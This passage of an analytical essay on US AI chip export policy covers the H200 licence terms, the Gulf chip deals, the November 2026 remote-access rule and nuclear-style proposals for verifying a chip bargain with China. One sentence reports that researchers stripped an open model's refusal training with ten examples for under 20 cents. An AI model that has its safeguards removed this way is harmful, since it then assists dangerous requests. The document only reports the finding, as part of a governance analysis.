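Close allies faced few limits. Most other countries had a national allocation equivalent to about 50,000 H100s up to 2027. The White House said a government could double its allocation by signing an arrangement to align its export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

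A company could obtain more chips by becoming a "validated end user". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that such a company would have its own allocation, which would not count against the host country's. In return, it had to meet requirements on ownership, staff, suppliers and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest standard for unclassified data in commercial clouds.

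This scheme was the closest American chip policy had come to the nuclear exchange, because a recipient could get more technology by accepting more conditions. But the conditions were meant to stop theft and diversion. A Brazilian company that kept its chips secure could train whatever it liked on them, whereas Brazil has to promise what it will do with the plutonium from a reactor. China could not take part because the scheme excluded companies from countries under an American arms embargo.

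Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration issued a press release saying it would rescind and replace the rule, and the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the head of Congress's audit office whether the press release legally counted as a rule. The department did not file the formal rescission until November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Because the main conditions never applied, nobody knows how many governments would have accepted them.

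### The Gulf deals

President Trump preferred separate deals to a general formula. The most important were with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had money, cheap energy and close commercial ties with China.

The UAE began making concessions before Trump returned to office. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware. G42's investment fund then sold its shares in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed a binding security agreement with assurances to the US and UAE governments.

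During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it would build at home. Reuters reported that the preliminary terms allowed the UAE 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, of which G42 would get a fifth. The main buyer in Saudi Arabia was Humain, a new state-backed company whose chief executive said it would not buy equipment from Huawei.

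The first approvals were much smaller. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to send the UAE chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. In November it authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met security and reporting requirements. These figures are upper limits, and deliveries may have been lower.

The department did not publish the requirements, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are. American officials check compliance mainly through the companies' reports. Where Microsoft or another American company runs the data centre, its staff can also see who uses the chips, which may be a better check than an occasional inspection. But that company has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with its hosts. There is also no neutral body like the IAEA to settle a dispute over missing chips.

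The United States obtained investment and some partly verifiable promises about China's access to the chips. It did not announce any limit on the AI that the Gulf states themselves could develop. These terms resemble China's nuclear promises in 1996 and 1997 about Pakistan and Iran more than the UAE's renunciation of enrichment.

The value of these concessions became less clear when the United States approved chip sales to China itself. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that countries that aligned with Washington hoping for preferential access may now reasonably ask what they gained. The Gulf companies did gain access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation that China still cannot legally import.

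### The H20 and the 15 percent

Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, reducing its computing power to stay under the 2023 limits. The Trump administration nevertheless began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, then agreed in July to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

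The United States thus asked for magnets and a payment, but neither government announced a new limit on how Chinese companies could use the H20. The payment was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging for licence applications. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that the US government had not yet issued a regulation to collect the payment.

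Beijing's response showed how hard it would be to add verification to such a sale. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or remote off switch. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth the following quarter. At 15 percent, the U.S. government's share would have been $7.5 million.

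American advocates of chip governance features saw location checks as a way to make exports safer, but China's regulator treated the proposal alone as a reason to distrust the chips. The objection may have been partly a pretext, because Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. If the fear is genuine, Nvidia might be able to reduce it with features that Chinese engineers could examine, but a better design will not help if Beijing mainly wants to build up Huawei.

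### The rule for the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the licence terms in January. The bureau can still deny a licence to an exporter that meets these terms.

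| Condition | Main evidence | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Processing performance and memory speed below set ceilings | Tests by an independent American laboratory before export | The power of each chip |
| Exports to China of no more than half the amount shipped to American customers | The exporter's sales figures | Quantity |
| No delay to American orders and no diversion of factory capacity | The exporter's certification and supporting data | Effects on American buyers |
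| No military, intelligence or weapons use, including by remote access | The buyer's customer checks and a list of certain foreign remote users | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| No transfer of trained models to undisclosed users without permission | Assurances obtained through the buyer | The spread of models trained by cloud companies or their customers |

The quantity limit applies to each type of chip and counts all shipments since that chip went on sale. If Nvidia had supplied American customers with a million H200s, for example, it could send China up to 500,000. The limit rises with American sales and doesn't count the chips that China makes, smuggles or rents abroad, so it keeps China behind the United States in H200s but doesn't cap China's total computing power.

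The laboratory tests are the most independent check, but they verify only that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale and must do all testing in the United States, but it can test just a sample from each batch. Once the chips leave the country, the US government depends heavily on what Chinese buyers tell Nvidia about their own customers.

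The condition on trained models comes closest to limiting Chinese AI. It applies where the buyer or another user of the chips rents out computing power, and it covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Read literally, it would prevent a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model trained on H200s without the bureau's agreement. This could be a serious restriction, since Chinese companies publish many of their best models. But outsiders cannot reliably tell from a model's weights which chips it was trained on, and a company with both Nvidia and Huawei chips could say it used Huawei's.

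The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely confirm the exporter's certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". The H200 rule does not give American officials a right to enter a Chinese data centre, and in practice they need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit one. Even the modest nuclear arrangements of 1998 went further by giving Americans regular visits. Under the H200 rule, companies take on all the obligations and the Chinese government promises nothing.

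The rule also does not mention the 25 percent payment. The United States collects it through a tariff on chips that enter the country before going on to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new licensing policy applies only to exports from the United States. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States to qualify, and Nvidia pays the tariff when they do.

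The administration's handling of applications also casts doubt on how carefully it would enforce these terms. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Case-by-case review is only useful if officials have time to do it, though this pressure does not show that the department approved unsuitable buyers.

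### Why the licensed chips did not move

The United States allowed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to receive H200 chips. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) puts the limit at 75,000 chips per buyer, while *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts it at 100,000. At the lower limit, ten companies could have bought 750,000 chips in total.

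In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The delay was now on the Chinese side. That month, Chinese officials told several companies that they could get permission to import limited numbers for training AI models. Beijing's quota was much tighter than Washington's. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the total might be less than 200,000 and that Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running the models.

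ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. But most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Stan reports that Chinese customs was still blocking H200s in mid-September.

By early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to October 25. Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

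These figures are hard to reconcile. If the quarter's sales had included all 600,000 stored chips, the price would have been only $4,000 each, far below what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not counted most of the stored chips as sales in that quarter, or the estimate of how many were stored, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high. If the tariff applied to the full value of the reported sales, the US government would have received about $600 million. Unlike the proceeds from the H20, that is a substantial sum, but collecting it does not serve as a safeguard.

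Chinese companies wanted more chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

The Chinese government was less enthusiastic because it did not want to depend on American technology. The Trump administration hoped that it would. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Kessler defended the sales by saying that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Like Miller's account of nuclear fuel, this reasoning assumes that a supplier gains influence over a customer who comes to rely on it. Sweden drifted into such reliance, but Beijing saw the danger in advance and rationed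 chip imports. An American negotiator would therefore have to persuade the Chinese state to accept a chip bargain, however much Alibaba or ByteDance wanted one.

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also get access to American chips by renting them in other countries. The United States required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere, and the bureau repeated this in guidance of May 31, 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). But the bureau had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. American controls therefore did not stop a foreign data centre from serving Chinese customers who could not have bought the hardware, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

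This mattered more as companies built large data centres in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Diffusion Rule was on the books but not in force. Washington had abandoned a scheme under which it asked for security commitments, and for eighteen months it had no similar replacement.

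The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this route. Besides the licence requirement for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

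Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because it applies to data centres linked to work as one. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the department considers less of a threat. Inspectors might find that exemption hard to apply, since the same chips can run video recommendations or train a language model.

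Rented computing time would be a promising offer in a chip bargain. The owner can see how many chips a customer uses and can cut off access at once, which suppliers could never do with a finished reactor. The new rule places obligations on data centre operators in other countries but none on Beijing. It again mostly denies access, with licences as possible exceptions. It could instead have offered Chinese companies rented computing time in return for disclosing large training runs, for example.

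The rule also showed that the American government was divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, although BIS is responsible for export controls. Asked about a related dispute between departments, Trump said one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. Chinese officials would have reason to wonder how long any American offer would last.

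### The Trump–Xi talks

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they talked about common safety standards but did not sign anything. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up. Within hours of the meeting, news broke that Washington had cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, but neither government presented the sales as something given in return for a promise about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead". ORF Middle East points out that this reasoning makes cooperation depend on a lead that may not last.

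Xi's visit to Washington in September had a more concrete result. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to, but it does not require either side to reveal what it is building.

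The leaders met again in Shenzhen that November, the week the new rule on data centres took effect. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Such a promise would be extremely hard to verify, because inspectors cannot tell from a chip or a data centre who approved a strike.

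As of early December 2026, the United States has not publicly traded access to AI chips for limits on the AI that China develops. China has also not agreed to put governance features on chips made by Huawei or other Chinese companies, and no public account of the 2026 talks mentions an American request for them. The H200 licences restrict military use and the transfer of some models, but they bind only the companies that buy the chips, and Beijing has allowed few of their orders.

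## 2023 to 2026: proposals for a nuclear-style chip bargain, and how one with China would work

The US government has not offered China chips in return for limits on AI, but researchers have been drafting such exchanges for several years, mostly drawing on nuclear history. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between great powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Writers on institutions often cite the IAEA, though most doubt that anyone could copy it directly.

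Few of these works treat nuclear history as a model to copy. Some borrow its vocabulary, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. Others use failures such as the Baruch Plan as warnings, or point out that governments once seriously discussed handing a whole technology to an international body. A chip bargain depends more on the comparison, because it assumes that governments can repeat the exchange of cooperation for safeguards.

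### Two schemes for the United States and its allies

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed three linked commitments. Member states would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing away from states that did not join. The benefits might be subsidised use of AI models, reserved computing capacity, help with adapting models to local needs, or cash.

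O'Keefe worried that a member might collect chips or models, then leave and keep them, as India kept the CIRUS reactor after breaking with its suppliers. The benefits should therefore be hard for a defector to keep, such as access to a model in someone else's data centre rather than delivered chips.

An international organisation would set the standards and national governments would apply them. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review each other, and the United States and other influential members would use their intelligence agencies to monitor compliance. A state that broke the rules could lose access to chips and software. O'Keefe concedes that nobody knows whether such monitoring can work at an acceptable cost, and that governments would find it harder to restrain their own AI projects than those of private companies.

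Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, went into more detail. An International AI Agency would write safeguards for frontier AI and check that countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on Article III of the NPT, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had not passed the agency's checks. Belfield would build up the agreement in four phases:

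1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it.
2. Sellers and buyers keep a chain of custody, so that if a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible. Auditors visit suppliers and data centres at random.
3. Manufacturers add governance features. These could check a chip's location, limit how many chips a user can link together, require a licence that expires, or block a large training run until several parties approve it.
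4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency's system.

An excluded state could return by adopting the safeguards and showing that it followed them. The NPT gave India no such route unless it disarmed, and the suppliers eventually exempted it from their rule.

Neither scheme depends on Chinese membership. Belfield expected an agency of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the export controls, and Western fears of espionage. To the objection that this would antagonise China further, Belfield replied that the path back would at least give Beijing something the existing controls did not. The plan also includes a joint American and allied AI project, whose last phase provides for agreements with adversaries.

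O'Keefe left open whether only democracies could join Chips for Peace. The scheme relies on the United States and its allies accounting for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe warned that if China built its own chip industry, the scheme would be seriously weaker without China as a member.

### Chips that two rivals could trust

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start with the problem that the two alliance schemes postpone. Their design puts a second processor, called a guarantee processor, in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip. This processor could prove to an outsider that the chip had followed an agreed rule, or stop the chip from breaking one.

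China and the United States would each suspect that a guarantee processor designed by the other contained a backdoor. Engineers from both countries could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own processor to the same specification. The device would lock whenever the two gave different answers, so a backdoor in only one of them would be useless. Each side might also build its own protective case, with one fitted inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such duplication might raise the cost of security from, say, 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent, and they think a bargain could still work at that cost.

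Both sides would also have to watch the factories, since someone could alter a sound design during production. Inspectors could take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a government added *n* altered devices to the output, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>. That is 63 percent for 1,000 altered devices, 95 percent for 3,000, and nearly 100 percent for 10,000. Sampling would therefore be a good way to detect a secret cluster for training large models, which would need many altered devices, provided the inspectors could recognise one. It would probably miss a spy who wanted to copy a model out of a protected data centre, since that might take only one altered device.

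Ansari argues that chips need to meet the standard of an IAEA seal, which a determined state can break but not without leaving evidence. Chips are some way from meeting even that standard, because the features a treaty would need most are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its calculations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a hostile owner could access them through the chip's control software.

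| Proposal | What a state would get | What it would accept | How others would check | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Chips, cloud computing and a share of AI's benefits | Safety rules for frontier AI | Inspections, peer review, intelligence | Left open |
| Belfield | The most advanced chips | International safeguards on frontier AI | Registry, audits, features on chips | Probably outside at first |
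| Aarne and Petrie | Confidence that its rivals are keeping the same rules | Whatever rules the parties agree | Jointly trusted features, factory oversight, registers of chips and data centres | Design suits rival blocs |

Unlike the other proposals, Aarne and Petrie's scheme follows the tradition of the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. Each side's main reward is the other's restraint, and the scheme could operate without any trade in chips. A bargain with China would probably need to offer both restraint and trade in chips.

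### Objections to the comparison

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and everyone agrees that 90 percent enrichment is for bombs or a few special reactors. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, because the same chip, running the same kind of calculation, can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

Belfield proposes, as several governments have also done, counting the calculations used in training and examining only models above a threshold, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a rule affects few companies, and it can be applied before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But it uses the amount of computation as a proxy for danger. Ansari notes that developers could stay under a threshold by splitting up the training or by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The IAEA's figure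 of 8 kg of plutonium is also somewhat arbitrary, but the physics behind it does not change, whereas negotiators would have to keep revising an AI threshold as methods improved.

Another approach is an "if-then commitment", under which developers may continue until tests show that a model has a listed dangerous ability, and must then stop or add protections. This targets the danger directly, but inspectors would have to test the models, and both governments would probably be even more reluctant to let a rival test their models than to let it count their chips.

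AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) focuses on whether suppliers can keep AI from anyone. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. It argues that plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition but chips do not, because smugglers can move chips and Chinese companies may learn to make them.

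Belfield had argued the reverse a year earlier. Each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have one to three.

Both arguments are too simple. India, Pakistan and North Korea all made their own bomb material, so nuclear suppliers never had the complete control that AI Frontiers credits them with. Belfield relied on assessments that smuggling was small, which newer estimates contradict. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, smugglers had brought chips with as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

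*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, concludes from trade data and private sources that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Its data show China recording 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Ordinary servers and legal trade through third countries account for some of the gap, so it does not measure smuggling directly.

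Suppliers' control is imperfect, but they have still kept a great deal of AI computing power out of China, which gives them something worth trading. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Without controls, American companies would still have bought more than Chinese ones, but probably not seven times as much.

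Copying is a more serious problem. A trained model is a file, and once its developer publishes it, no inspector can get it back. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the website Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run the smaller ones on home computers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in one experiment researchers removed these refusals with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

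Gomes concludes that governments should build the controls into hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running and an international institution similar in function to the IAEA. This makes sense for large-scale use, because a government that copies a frontier model still needs huge numbers of chips to run it for millions of users or automated agents, and more to train its successor. But the controls would miss a small group running a modest model on an ordinary computer. A chip bargain could therefore limit how much advanced AI a country trains and runs, but it could not stop the country from obtaining any particular published model.

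AI Frontiers also points out that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, like that of engines or electricity. This would make a chip bargain easier to inspect, because inspectors could lose track of several hundred chips without much harm. But it would also make the bargain harder to negotiate, because there is no obvious point at which to set a limit. Each government would judge a proposed limit by its effect on the gap between them, and only the country in the lead would want one that preserved the gap.

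The paper accepts that superintelligence could give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, but treats the idea as unproven. If it is true, a small hidden lead could be decisive, and inspectors would have to be much stricter.

Finally, a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to make them. Belfield replied that the existing export controls already create this incentive, so a bargain would not add to it. That is a reasonable defence of replacing the controls with a bargain, but it does not show that the leverage will last. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise by at least 60 percent in 2026, based on orders from Chinese technology companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). AI Frontiers argues that controls only gain time and that policymakers should decide how to use it. It favours using that time to work on technical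 standards, through bodies like the one that governs civil aviation. The same reasoning could also support offering China a bargain soon, while American chips are still much better.

The nuclear comparison is strongest on verification. As Hatz summarises it, Baker's 2023 study found that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become no harder than nuclear problems governments have already solved, if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods early. But governments have been slow to develop them.

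### Nuclear terms translated into chips

| Nuclear arrangement | Equivalent for chips | Who accepted the nuclear version |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific safeguards | Inspection of imported chips only | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Comprehensive safeguards | Inspection of, or features on, every AI chip in the country | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT |
| Separation plan | A list of civilian data centres open to inspectors | India |
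| Voluntary offer | A list of data centres from which inspectors choose a few | The five recognised weapon states, including China |
| Additional Protocol | Visits to undeclared data centres and to the factories that make chips and memory | States that chose to adopt it |
| No enrichment or reprocessing | No factories for advanced AI chips | The United Arab Emirates |

Belfield compares chips to uranium and AI training to enrichment, since training turns a harmless input into something potentially dangerous. For a bargain, though, the chip factory is the better match for an enrichment plant, because either one frees the recipient from its supplier. China already has chip factories and will not close them, so a bargain with China cannot include terms like the UAE's.

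Inspecting only imported chips would be the easiest arrangement to negotiate. Inspectors could check that each chip was in the right data centre and, if the chip had the right features, roughly determine what it was doing. American officials would get more access than the H200 licences give them, and China would keep full control of everything Huawei makes.

Features on every Chinese accelerator would put China under the equivalent of comprehensive safeguards, which India refused and the NPT does not require of China. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China would probably insist on the same features in American data centres.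 Because the United States has far more AI chips, identical rules would expose much more American computing than Chinese, and Congress might object more strongly than Beijing.

A compromise could use a civilian list modelled on India's separation plan, but the list would work less well for data centres than for reactors. Technicians can move chips by truck, which they can't do with a reactor, and a military customer can use a listed data centre from the other side of the country.

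A trained model is also harder to track than plutonium. IAEA safeguards in India follow plutonium from an inspected reactor wherever it goes, because inspectors can weigh it and seal the container. Engineers who train a model in a listed data centre can copy it over a cable to a military one and leave the original in place for inspectors to see. A civilian list would therefore need rules about what the listed data centres may train, and some way to check the training as well as the chips.

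### An invented example of chip substitution

The physicists who studied the US–India deal calculated how much Indian uranium the imports would free for weapons. The same reasoning applies to chips, as shown by the following invented example, which assumes all the chips are equally powerful.

1. A country makes 1 million AI chips. It uses 800,000 for civilian work and 200,000 for military work.
2. It imports 800,000 chips, which inspectors confirm are doing only civilian work.
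3. The imports take over all the civilian work, which frees 800,000 domestic chips.
4. The military can now have 200,000 + 800,000 = 1 million chips, none of them open to inspection.

Military computing power has grown fivefold, even though every imported chip is where it should be. Meanwhile, the share of the country's chips under inspection has risen from zero to 44 percent, which both governments could present as a success.

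| Terms | Chips under inspection | Chips outside inspection | Chips the military could have without cutting civilian work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imports | 0 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Imports, with inspection of imported chips only | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Imports, plus features on half the domestic chips | 1,300,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Imports, plus a cap of 200,000 uninspected chips | 1,600,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
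| Imports, plus features on all domestic chips | 1,800,000 | 0 | Whatever the agreement allows |

The table assumes that chips under inspection do only civilian work. Under the cap, the country must open 800,000 of its own chips to inspectors. Its civilian economy gets twice as many chips as before, and its military gains nothing. A chip bargain should achieve this result, which requires limits on chips that the supplier never sold.

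If all domestic chips had these features, the result would depend on what the features do. If they only reported a chip's location, the military could still take a million chips, though outsiders would know about it. To prevent this, the features would have to block forbidden work, or the agreement would need a separate limit that the features could help verify. Hiding even 5 percent of domestic production from inspectors would give the military 50,000 more chips, increasing its original supply by a quarter.

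The example also assumes that civilian users have all the chips they want. If they wanted more, they would put some of the imports to new uses instead of giving up domestic chips. The number of chips freed equals imports minus the growth in civilian use. If civilian use grew by 500,000, the deal would free 300,000 chips and the military would have 500,000.

Chinese companies are short of chips, so American imports would probably free fewer domestic ones than the extreme case suggests. But Beijing can tell companies which chips to use, and it could move domestic chips to the military even if civilian demand remained unmet. The number freed also depends on how powerful the imports are. If each did the work of two domestic chips, 400,000 imports would be enough to free all 800,000 domestic chips.

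### Counting China's chips

A cap on uninspected chips would mean little unless inspectors knew how many chips the country already had. Estimates of China's smuggled chips alone range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the gap between those figures is larger than Huawei's entire output will be in 2026. Inspectors faced the same problem in working out how much plutonium North Korea had already made. China would have to declare chips that its companies acquired illegally, and might refuse unless Washington promised not to punish the buyers.

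New production would be easier to count. Advanced AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can get HBM from only two Chinese companies, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Inspectors at their factories could work out how many AI chips Chinese HBM could support at most.

About half of Huawei's 2026 output is a chip called the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a slower type of memory also found in phones and laptops. Huawei didn't design it to avoid inspection, but counting HBM would miss it. Inspectors would therefore also have to count processors at the factories of SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, and keep looking for smuggled parts.

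### Leverage after the first delivery

A reactor needs new fuel for decades, so its supplier can repeatedly reconsider the relationship. India learned this at Tarapur and built up a fuel reserve. A chip needs only electricity and maintenance, so if the United States sold China 800,000 chips and then stopped, the cutoff would not immediately disable any of them.

They would, however, lose value as better chips appeared. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, if a country bought chips with 10 percent of the computing power sold worldwide in one quarter, those chips would equal 4 percent of a quarter's sales after one year, 1.6 percent after two years, and about 0.6 percent after three.

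Belfield concludes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile and that a company without new ones cannot stay at the frontier. This holds for the race to build the best models, but many uses do not depend on being ahead. A surveillance system or weapons simulation that runs well on today's chips will run just as well on them in three years, and better software may make it faster. A cutoff would threaten China's future position much more than its existing abilities, so the threat of one suits a bargain about frontier training better than one about military use.

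| What the supplier provides | Effect of a cutoff | How the recipient can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | The reactor stops when its reserve runs out | Stockpile fuel, find other suppliers |
| Chips | They keep working but fall behind | Buy early, develop its own |
| Chips with a licence that expires | They slow down or stop | Refuse to buy them, or defeat the mechanism |
| Rented computing time | Access ends at once | Keep essential work on its own chips |

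A licence that expires would give a chip supplier nearly as much leverage as a fuel supplier has. It is also the feature China would be least likely to accept from the United States. China summoned Nvidia over a mere suspicion that the H20 had an off switch. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the processor that controls the other bloc's chips, it might use a hidden flaw to restrict them in ways nobody had agreed to.

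Rented computing avoids this fight, since everyone already understands that the owner can end the service. But Beijing would be very unlikely to put military or other essential work in a data centre that Americans could switch off. Chinese companies would use rented chips for commercial work and keep their own for state work, which is the substitution effect again.

### What American chips are worth to Beijing in late 2026

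China's own production is growing quickly from a low level. The figures for 2026 in the table are Epoch AI's middle estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 percent as much computing power, and the true share may be lower. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, so the company would have to ship many more in the second half to reach 1.5 million.

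Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does roughly half as many calculations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its memory is about as fast as the H100's, which helps when running models. Huawei also links many more chips into one system than Nvidia does, and plans a system of 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei has not published measurements of how well such a system performs.

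Software is another weakness. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not finish, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

Memory may soon limit Huawei more than its chip designs do. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will contain Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 or so will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies either stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024 or have smuggled in since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026.

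Huawei is speeding up its chip releases, even though a new design will not produce more memory. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September the company moved the training version of its next chip forward by nine months, while admitting that it could not meet demand.

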